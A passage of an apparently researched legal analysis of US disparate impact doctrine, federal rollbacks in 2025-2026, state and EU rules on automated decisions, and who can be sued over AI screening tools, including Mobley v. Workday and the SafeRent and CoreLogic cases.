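| Employer | White candidates picked | Black candidates picked | Ratio | Standard deviations |
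|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 of 400 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| Small employer | 20 of 40 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.70 | 1.1 |
| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 2,350 of 5,000 (47%) | 0.94 | 3.5 |

The small employer has the same rates as the original employer and fails the four-fifths rule, but chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Picking three more Black candidates would have made its rates equal. The large employer passes the four-fifths rule comfortably, although chance is a very unlikely explanation for its gap. At the white rate, it would have interviewed another 150 Black candidates.

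Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.80 may count if the gap is both statistically and practically significant. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* showed that, in many situations, applying the rule mechanically leads to large errors, both finding disparities that do not exist and missing real ones.

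The ratio can also be close to 1 when refusal rates differ greatly. If a tool accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, but the tool refuses the second group five times as often. This matters most when acceptance is the norm, as when an agency renews benefits.

Legal exposure depends heavily on the number of decisions. A model that ranks applicants for a national retailer will produce statistically significant gaps even when the gaps are small, while a landlord with 20 flats may never have enough applicants for a claimant to prove a disparity.

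### Age and housing

Older workers have a weaker claim. In the Supreme Court's *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), police officers in Mississippi challenged a pay plan that gave larger percentage raises to officers with less than five years' service. Raises of more than 10% went to 66.2% of officers under 40, but only 45.3% of those over 40. The Court held that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 allows disparate impact claims, but ruled for the city. The officers had not identified which part of the plan caused the gap, and matching what nearby forces paid junior officers was a "reasonable factor other than age". The Act does not require an employer to choose the least harmful reasonable option, so the officers could not win by proposing a fairer plan. In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the Court added that the employer has to prove its factor was reasonable.

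If the 200 candidates in the hiring example had been over 40 instead of Black, they could not have won by pointing to the second model, and they might not have been able to sue at all. Congress added applicants to Title VII's disparate impact provision in 1972, but the matching provision on age refers only to "employees". Rejected applicants' right to use that provision is disputed, which matters for suits over hiring software, such as *Mobley v. Workday*.

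Housing claims follow steps similar to Title VII's but can fail sooner. In the Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), a nonprofit argued that a state agency was directing too much low-income housing to mostly Black inner-city areas. The agency had approved tax credits for 49.7% of proposed units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, but for only 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were. The Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act of 1968 allows disparate impact claims. But under a "robust causality requirement", a plaintiff who shows a statistical gap must also identify a policy that caused it. The Court also said that judges should deal with weak claims promptly.

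Some lower courts have made the causation requirement very demanding. According to the Pro Bono Desk Manual's *Discriminatory Effect*, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi accepts only two kinds of proof: that a change in how the defendant enforced its policy caused the disparity, or that the policy itself made the minority group the dominant one among the people affected. In 2019 that court upheld the dismissal of a case against Dallas-area landlords who refused tenants with federal housing vouchers (*Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co.*, as summarized by Justia). Morris-Sammons (2025) argues in *Pleading for Housing Justice* that the causation requirement has led courts to ignore the history of segregation.

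A landlord's model might reject anyone with an old eviction filing, in a city where Black renters have more of them. The landlord can say that it did not create that difference. On the strict view, this argument may end the case before the landlord has to show that old filings predict missed rent. Duke Power could have made the same argument, since it did not create the racial gap in high school graduation. But the Court in *Griggs* treated inferior, segregated schooling as part of why the diploma rule was unfair.

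| | Employment (Title VII) | Age (employment) | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's first task | Show that a specific practice causes a disparity | Show that a specific practice causes a disparity | Show a robust causal link between a policy and the disparity |
| Defendant's justification | Job-related and consistent with business necessity | A reasonable factor other than age | Necessary to achieve a valid interest |
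| Less discriminatory alternative | Plaintiff can win with one that the employer refuses | Not considered | Plaintiff can win with one that serves the same interest |

### Public services

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include many state benefit schemes, schools and hospitals. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's decision to offer its driving licence test only in English. Two lower courts found that the policy had the effect of discriminating by national origin. The Supreme Court did not examine that finding. It ruled, five to four, that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, and cannot sue to enforce federal regulations that prohibited practices with discriminatory effects.

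In the earlier example, an agency ends a family's food assistance after its model misreads a payslip. Suppose the model makes this mistake three times as often with payslips in Spanish. Even with strong statistics, the affected families could not bring a disparate impact suit under Title VI. They would have to prove that the agency intended the result, or rely on federal agencies, which have withdrawn their support for disparate impact claims. An employer whose model made the same mistake about job applicants would have to defend it in court.

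### Harms outside the doctrine

In a disparate impact claim, an employer has to show that a selection tool works only after the plaintiff has shown that it produces a disparity between groups. If a company rejected half its applicants at random, it would turn away many good candidates, but at similar rates in every group, so a court would not ask about business necessity. Nor would a court ask about it for an inaccurate model whose rejection rates were similar across groups.

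A tool can also select two groups at the same rate but make more mistakes about one of them. Suppose a tool that scores recorded interviews picks 40% of native English speakers and 40% of everyone else. Its scores are accurate for the native speakers but nearly random for the others, because it cannot process their speech reliably. The best candidates among the others lose out because of how they speak, even though the ratio of the selection rates is 1.0.

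The doctrine also covers only the groups named in each statute. Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and the housing law adds disability and families with children. Neither names poor people, carers with gaps in their employment or residents of a particular postcode. These people have a claim only if the disadvantage also falls on a listed group, which is why the nonprofit in the Dallas voucher case had to argue about race. Congress has removed some claims as well. Since 1988, landlords have been able to exclude people convicted of making or distributing illegal drugs, whatever the effect on different races.

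Finally, a claim requires figures, but a rejected applicant sees only one refusal, not the 600 decisions needed to calculate a ratio. Large employers have had to report the race and sex of their workers to the government, but in July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending these reports. According to the law firm Seyfarth, one commissioner defended them as necessary for disparate impact work, and they remain compulsory until the agency issues a final rule. Even while they are required, the reports seldom prove a case about a screening tool, because they count an employer's workers, not the applicants its software rejected.

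### The quota objection

The main objection to the doctrine is that it pushes employers towards racial quotas. In the hiring example, a proper study of whether the model predicts job performance could take months. The employer could instead replace eight white candidates on the interview list with eight Black ones. The rates would become 48% and 39%, the ratio would pass 0.80, and an enforcement agency might not investigate further. A June 2026 Justice Department opinion raised this objection to the EEOC's guidelines and called them unconstitutional. In a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2026), the department wrote that the doctrine as usually interpreted "functions as a qualified racial-proportionality mandate". The opinion does not change Title VII or stop private lawsuits (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*).

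Defenders reply that the swap is itself illegal. In *Griggs*, the Court described "discriminatory preference for any group, minority or majority" as exactly what Congress had banned. Defenders add that an employer whose practice produces a disparity can keep it if the employer proves business necessity and no suitable alternative exists. In *Inclusive Communities*, the majority accepted that careless use of the doctrine could lead to quotas, and pointed to the causation requirement as a safeguard. It also told judges to remove the offending practice by race-neutral means where possible. The trial judge in that case had done so by awarding points for building near good schools, with no racial target.

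This reply works well in court but less well for personnel decisions, because an employer may want to avoid being sued in the first place. How often employers quietly adjust their numbers is an empirical question that neither side's legal arguments settle. The majority in *Inclusive Communities* observed that decades of housing claims had not had dire consequences, but it cited no measurements.

Justice Thomas argued in dissent that Title VII's ban on actions taken "because of" race requires intent, so *Griggs* was wrong from the start. This objection matters less for employment now that Congress has put disparate impact into the statute. But a statute cannot override the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) Justice Scalia warned of a coming "war between disparate impact and equal protection" (reproduced in Spill's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes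 That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII*). In that case, a city had thrown out a promotion exam because too few Black firefighters passed, and the Court found that this was intentional discrimination against those who had passed.

An employer that switches to the second model in the example before anyone applies is in a better legal position than that city, because nobody loses a result they already earned and the new model applies the same rule to every candidate. But the employer would still have chosen the model partly because of its results by race. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that is lawful, so an employer takes some legal risk whether or not it looks for a less discriminatory model.

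## Which US, state and EU rules apply at the end of 2026

In 2022 and 2023, two US agencies explained how existing law applied to automated decisions about loans and jobs. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has withdrawn part of that guidance and told agencies to stop enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. Congress has not changed the statutes, so a Black applicant rejected by a hiring model can still sue, but without the federal government's help. Colorado, California and the European Union have adopted rules specifically for automated decisions, but many of the duties don't start until 2027.

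### What federal agencies told lenders and employers

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending and requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give specific reasons in an *adverse action notice*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Act, told lenders in Circular 2022-03 that this duty applies in full when a complex algorithm makes the decision. A lender therefore cannot lawfully use a model for a credit decision if it cannot tell why the model refused the applicant.

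CFPB Circular 2023-03 addresses lenders that pick the nearest reason on the agency's sample form. Suppose a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because, according to its model, people who shop at certain discount stores repay less often. Giving "insufficient income" as the reason would be false, and the CFPB considered even "purchasing history" too vague. The lender would probably have to name the kind of shop or purchase.

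These notices help with some harms that discrimination law misses. For example, a customer of any race can dispute her record if she learns that a lender refused her over a debt she never had. But a lender only has to give its actual reason, even if it is a bad one, so the discount-store customer gets an explanation but still has the lower limit.

It is unclear how far the CFPB still stands by the two circulars. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents and said it would issue new guidance only where necessary. Lenders have the same duties either way, because the circulars interpreted requirements in the Act and its main regulation, Regulation B. The CFPB rewrote parts of Regulation B in 2026, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of them to the notice requirement.

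The EEOC issued two documents about hiring software. In May 2022 it explained how such software can violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. For example, a program that scores recorded interviews may mark down a candidate with a speech impairment who could do the job well. This candidate does not need statistics about other applicants to show a violation, because the Act protects individuals from tests that screen them out over a disability. It also entitles them to reasonable adjustments, such as a different test. The EEOC warned that when vendors call their software "bias-free", they usually mean race and sex, and that checking group averages would not reveal how the software treats a particular disability.

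In May 2023 the EEOC confirmed that software for ranking or rejecting applicants counts as a selection procedure under Title VII, just as a written exam does. The agency told employers they could be liable for a tool a vendor had designed, and encouraged them to test its effects regularly.

The EEOC took both documents off its website in January 2025, within days of President Trump's inauguration. Neither had the force of law, and both statutes still apply, so employers mainly lost a plain account of what the agency expected. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC when it published the documents, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that traditional civil rights law remains one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for these systems until Congress passes a new law.

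### How the federal government reversed course

In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing any statute or regulation to the extent that it involves disparate impact. The Justice Department quotes the order's main objection, that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. The objection is exaggerated, since defendants can win in court despite a disparity, as the city of Jackson did.

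In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close, by the end of the month, every pending charge that rested only on disparate impact. Workers generally have to complain to the EEOC before suing under Title VII. When the agency closes a charge, it sends the worker a notice that allows 90 days to sue. The worker can still sue, but loses an investigator who could demand the employer's records at no cost to the worker. That loss is serious for an applicant who knows only about their own rejection and needs data on hundreds of applicants to show disparate impact.

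The CFPB went further in April 2026 and amended Regulation B, which for decades had recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) quotes the new text, under which the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau had never taken this position in the regulation's nearly 50 years. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

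The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), the nonprofit Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, have sued to overturn it (NFHA, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). The companies help lenders find and reduce bias in credit models, so they lose business if lenders no longer fear this kind of claim. Their part in the case suggests that some lenders test their models because of legal exposure, and might stop when that exposure falls.

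The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending, so lenders are subject to the new version for now, and both sides will be filing arguments until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The blog expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and says the CFPB may well win, because the Act lacks the wording about effects that usually supports disparate impact claims. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls the outcome unclear. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

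Lenders may benefit from the rule even if the court strikes it down. The Act protects lenders that follow an official CFPB regulation in good faith, even if a court later finds the regulation invalid. Suppose a bank stops checking its car loan model for racial disparities in August 2026, and a judge overturns the rule in 2027. Borrowers have five years to sue under the Act, but the bank could argue that the regulation covered the decisions it made before the ruling. It is open to dispute whether this defence extends to a general statement about what the Act does not prohibit.

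### The Justice Department's narrower test

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that the agency's reading of disparate-impact liability in employment is unconstitutional. The Office proposed to save the doctrine by narrowing it to practices that suggest intentional discrimination. Some headlines went further than the opinion, including Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*.

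Under the Office's version, a plaintiff has to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity. An employer only has to show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The plaintiff can then win only by identifying an alternative that is equally effective, taking cost into account.

These changes would reverse the result in the earlier hiring example, where the applicant could win by pointing to a second model with a smaller racial gap and a pass rate one percentage point lower. Under the Office's test, the employer could probably justify its model with much weaker evidence, and the second model would not help the applicant because it is slightly worse. An applicant could still win by pointing to an equally accurate model with a smaller racial gap.

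The Office relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Court might read Title VII the same way. But Congress wrote the employer's burden of proof into Title VII in 1991, and Duke Power lost *Griggs* even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office replies that this finding was doubtful, given the timing of the company's new tests.

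For now, the opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Arnall Golden Gregory advise employers to keep documenting why their screening practices are necessary. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to continue their own bias testing, a choice that already carried some legal risk either way.

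The EEOC has continued to withdraw guidance. On 28 October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records in hiring, with immediate effect. It has also sent the White House, for review, a plan to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported a projected effective date of January 2027, but no final rule appears to have been issued by early December. Rescission would not bind the other agencies that use the guidelines, but it would leave employers without the EEOC's guidance on how to prove that a test is job-related.

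### What the reversal left in place

The loss of agency enforcement matters most where people cannot sue. Since *Sandoval* ended private disparate impact suits under Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes, only federal agencies have been able to act on such claims, under their own regulations. The Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). If a school district's software wrongly flags Black pupils for discipline more often than white pupils, and nobody intended this, the Black pupils' families no longer have a federal route for a disparate impact complaint.

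A job applicant or tenant is better placed, because the Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact claims under both Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, and no agency can overrule it. In early 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its disparate impact regulations and leaving the standard to the courts. If HUD completes the repeal, plaintiffs would lose the more detailed rules they have relied on but could still bring disparate impact claims.

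The effect of the CFPB's rule depends on the type of loan, because mortgages fall under both the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, while car loans fall only under the second. If a bank used the same model for both, with the same racial disparity in each, a rejected mortgage applicant could still bring a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. A rejected car loan applicant would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

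| Decision | What federal agencies have dropped or plan to drop | What the person can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Job | EEOC disparate impact investigations, AI guidance and criminal records guidance; its part of the Uniform Guidelines is next | Private suits under Title VII and disability law |
| Car loan or credit card | The effects test in Regulation B | Adverse action notice; suits over intentional discrimination; a contested disparate impact claim |
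| Mortgage | The effects test in Regulation B | Adverse action notice; private suits under the Fair Housing Act |
| Rented home | HUD's disparate impact regulations, if it completes the repeal | Private suits under the Fair Housing Act; a notice if the refusal relied on a consumer report |
| School or other federally funded service | Title VI effects rules at several departments | Suits over intentional discrimination; the service's own appeals |

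Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has also abandoned discrimination cases that lack proof of intent. By contrast, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and health care, according to NFHA (2026).

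The change to Regulation B helps test what drives providers' restrictions because it reduced, on a known date, the legal risk of using a model for car loans. A provider that based its restrictions only on US legal exposure would have had a reason to relax them for consumer credit, unless it expected the court to restore the old rule.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, whose main duties never came into force. That act would have required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems' effects. The new law relies mainly on disclosure and individual remedies. Deployers have to tell people about automated tools that materially influence important decisions and explain unfavorable decisions. People can also correct wrong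 data and ask for human review.

The right to correct data is meant to fix mistakes like the misread payslip, which discrimination law doesn't cover if they affect every group equally. But it works only if people notice the error and have time to pursue it. The 2024 Act would have required the deployer to look for some problems before anyone complained. Because the attorney general enforces the new law, it is likely to create less legal exposure than a statute that let every rejected applicant sue.

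California has separate rules for employment discrimination and consumer privacy. Its employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Courts may consider whether an employer tested a system for bias, how good the tests were and what the employer did about the results. Testing can therefore help a company defend itself in California, although the Justice Department's opinion makes some companies nervous about testing.

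The privacy regulations begin to apply to automated decisions on 1 January 2027. They cover decisions to provide or deny loans, housing, education, work or health care. Businesses must notify people in advance, give information about the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them by involving a person who understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who signs a list of decisions without opening the files would not meet this requirement.

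Unlike federal discrimination law, this gives California businesses a direct legal reason to use human review. But the regulations cover larger for-profit businesses, so a state benefits agency has no duties under them. They would not protect the family that lost its food assistance, though they could protect a customer refused a car loan.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a judge strikes them down.

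### The European Union

The EU's AI Act instead regulates systems according to their purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under employment, the list includes software that filters job applications, allocates tasks based on personal traits or helps decide whom to dismiss. Under essential services, it includes systems used to assess creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or decide who qualifies for public benefits. Neither car insurance nor tenant screening by private landlords is named.

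The company that builds a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell those affected that it is using the system. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. These duties apply even if nobody has shown a disparity between groups. Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

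A benefits agency in an EU country would thus face duties that most US agencies do not. But the Act exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning documents into structured data. An agency could argue that a tool for reading payslips qualifies, even though a single wrong figure can end a family's payments. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which would include automatically evaluating their economic situation.

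The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, Europeans rely largely on older law. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The restriction can therefore still apply when a bank employee formally makes the final choice.

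## Who can be sued over an automated decision and what blocks a claim

When a landlord rejects a tenant based on AI screening software, the tenant could try to sue the landlord, the software's vendor or the provider of the AI model inside it. In the United States, both businesses that use automated decision tools and vendors that sell them have paid to settle discrimination claims, although vendors argue that they don't make the decisions. No provider of a general-purpose model appears to have been sued over a decision that a customer made with it.

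### Deployers

The EEOC's best-known case about hiring software, *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, involved a simple age rule. The defendants hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. Their software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, turning away more than 200 qualified applicants in 2020. One applicant found out by reapplying with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and getting an interview. Because someone had programmed the age limits, the EEOC could allege disparate treatment without statistics. The companies denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000, or at most about $1,800 per applicant. Anthropic's review requirement might not apply to such a rule today, because it exempts fixed formulas.

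The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that Earnest Operations, a student loan company, used a statistical model that put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by factoring in the average loan default rate of the college an applicant had attended. A separate rule automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The state also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusing them. Earnest settled in July 2025 for $2.5 million without admitting liability, and agreed to test its models. Having a person approve each refusal would not have addressed most of these allegations.

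### Vendors of screening software

Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021. The management company refused her because of a low score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. She sent references showing 16 years of rent paid on time, but the company replied that it could not override the result. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, she and other applicants argued that the score put Black and Hispanic voucher holders at a disadvantage because it relied on credit history and ignored their vouchers, which would have covered much of the rent.

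SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 the judge let the main discrimination claims against it proceed. In 2024 SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. It also agreed not to score voucher holders for five years unless independent experts had validated the score.

*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* had the opposite outcome. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who could not walk or speak after an accident, to move into her flat. CoreLogic's software reported a disqualifying criminal record. The record was a shoplifting charge that predated the accident and had ended without a conviction, but the leasing staff saw only that a record existed. Mikhail remained in a nursing home for more than another year.

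After a trial, the judge ruled in 2023 that CoreLogic was not liable under the Fair Housing Act, because the landlord had chosen which kinds of record to exclude and made the decision. Mikhail won $4,000 on a separate claim about access to his file. The SafeRent ruling came without a trial and decided only whether the allegations could support a claim. The products also differed in that SafeRent calculated a score with its own formula, while CoreLogic sorted records into categories the landlord had picked. A vendor's legal risk therefore seems to rise as its product replaces more of the customer's judgment.

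### Mobley v. Workday

The largest test of vendor liability, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, began on 21 February 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen applications, and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job that closely matched the work he was already doing as a contractor for the same company.

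Workday argued that discrimination law covers employers, not software companies. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed because the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. If employers had delegated applicant screening to Workday, as Mobley alleged, it could be liable as their agent, whether software or people did the screening. Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency because it did not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because knowing about a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it.

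Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly programs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers use it without knowing. If vendors cannot be agents, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. But she said a spreadsheet company is not an agent when an employer uses its program to filter out older workers, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

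Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (16 May 2025) allowed Mobley to invite other people to join the age claim. The proposed *collective*, a group whose members must each opt in, covered applicants aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been denied employment recommendations. One Workday tool graded how well applicants' skills matched a job, from "strong" to "low", though Workday said that its tools made no recommendations. Lin held that the applicants could bring a joint case even though employers used these grades differently, because they all claimed that the same system had made them compete on unequal terms. She applied a lenient standard and made no finding that the software discriminated. Workday had reported that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, according to Law and the Workplace's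 *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

The EEOC filed a brief supporting the claim against Workday, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Workday argued that the age discrimination statute lets employees but not job applicants bring disparate impact claims, the trade publication HR Dive (2026) reported. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta had held the same. Judge Lin disagreed in March 2026, relying partly on the EEOC's longstanding interpretation, even though the agency had by then turned against disparate impact claims.

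In June 2026 she also let the plaintiffs' California claims proceed, even for people who neither lived in California nor applied for jobs there, because they alleged that Workday ran the screening from its headquarters in the state. Speakers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by Duane Morris lawyers who defend employers, explained that an agent can be liable under California law for its own conduct even if its customer is not. A judge also ruled that month that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's case timeline, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The plaintiffs therefore have to measure any disparity themselves.

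Workday asked to immediately appeal the ruling on job applicants. Judge Lin refused in July 2026 because an early appeal would not bring the case closer to an end, as reported in Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The appeals court for California can still reverse her after a final judgment.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination collective against Workday. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break it up, which would leave its members to sue individually. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. In the two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises, Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000, and that recruiters made the decisions. The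 plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not record it.

Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features were harmless, because most job applications fail anyway and a disparity would appear only in the rejection rates. But the plaintiffs must prove the disparity, and they may not be able to without applicants' ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

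### Providers of general models

None of these defendants was sued for supplying a general model. The closest suit is against Eightfold AI, another hiring vendor. According to HR Dive, applicants allege that it secretly built reports on them from unverified outside sources and ranked them by their "likelihood of success". That claim fits a provider less well if it only processes a CV the employer supplied, because it has not gathered information about the applicant.

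Under the reasoning in *Mobley*, a general model could resemble either Workday or a spreadsheet, depending on what an employer asks it to do. Claude works like a spreadsheet if the employer asks it to remove applicants without a nursing licence, but it does the work that Workday allegedly did if the employer asks it which ten nurses to interview. Even then, a provider is an agent only if someone delegates a task to it. Workday sells a product for recruiting, while Anthropic could argue that it sells a general tool and forbids customers from leaving hiring decisions to that tool. A provider that advertised a hiring agent would find that argument harder to make.

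Other legal routes are no easier. A rejected applicant could sue the provider for negligence, but courts generally do not allow negligence claims between strangers over purely financial losses. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and can make AI developers liable. The rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so they do not cover a refused loan.

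The absence of lawsuits against providers means that their rules on high-stakes decisions guard against a risk that is mostly hypothetical so far. It does not prove that providers are safe from being sued, because an applicant seldom learns which model an employer used, and suing the employer is simpler.

### How contracts move responsibility

A usage policy can protect a provider even if it never changes what happens to applicants. In their 2025 commercial terms, both OpenAI and Anthropic required business customers to cover third parties' claims over uses that broke the providers' rules, a promise called an *indemnity*. Suppose a lender breaks a provider's human-review rule by having a model refuse 5,000 borrowers without anyone reading the files, and the borrowers sue both companies. The provider can ask the lender to pay for the provider's defence and any settlement. If the lender did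 review the files, the indemnity may not apply, but the provider can argue that a person made each decision.

Disclaimers can also help a defendant. When ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters, he sued OpenAI for defamation. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that the output could be wrong. That warning mattered because the person reading the output had seen it. A job applicant never sees or agrees to the provider's terms, so a disclaimer cannot take away their rights under Title VII.

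An indemnity is worth only as much as the customer can pay, and some courts have refused to enforce private contracts that shift the cost of discrimination. Title VII itself gives an employer no right to make others share the cost of its liability, as the Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers* (1981). The employer also remains liable to the applicant whatever its contracts provide. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The Duane Morris lawyers advise employers to negotiate their own indemnities and audit rights from vendors, so each company in the chain may be trying to pass the cost to another.

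Human review does not rule out a vendor's liability either. Workday says that employers always made the final choice, but Judge Lin reasoned that a tool can take part in a decision without making it alone. If she keeps to that view at trial, a provider's rule requiring human review will protect it less than the wording implies.

All this supports a version of the legal-exposure explanation in which providers are protecting themselves, however exposed their customers are. This would explain why providers set the same rules for hiring and benefits, which the customers' exposure cannot explain. A standard clause is easy for a provider to include in either area. But a provider that wanted only this protection could demand an indemnity for every claim about a customer's decisions and leave out the review rule.

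Anthropic's disclosure requirement fits the legal exposure explanation less well, because people who know that AI played a part in a decision are more likely to sue, though they may still not learn that Anthropic supplied the model. A provider that polices its rules closely might even increase its own legal risk, because under California law a company can be liable for knowingly helping an employer to discriminate. Mobley's first version of that claim failed partly because he had not alleged that Workday knew of any discrimination by its customers.

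### What blocks a claim

Discrimination law does not help the family that lost its food assistance over a misread payslip, because that mistake could happen to anyone. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection rarely helps either, since courts usually require only a rational basis for what a government does, unless it treats people differently on a ground such as race or sex.

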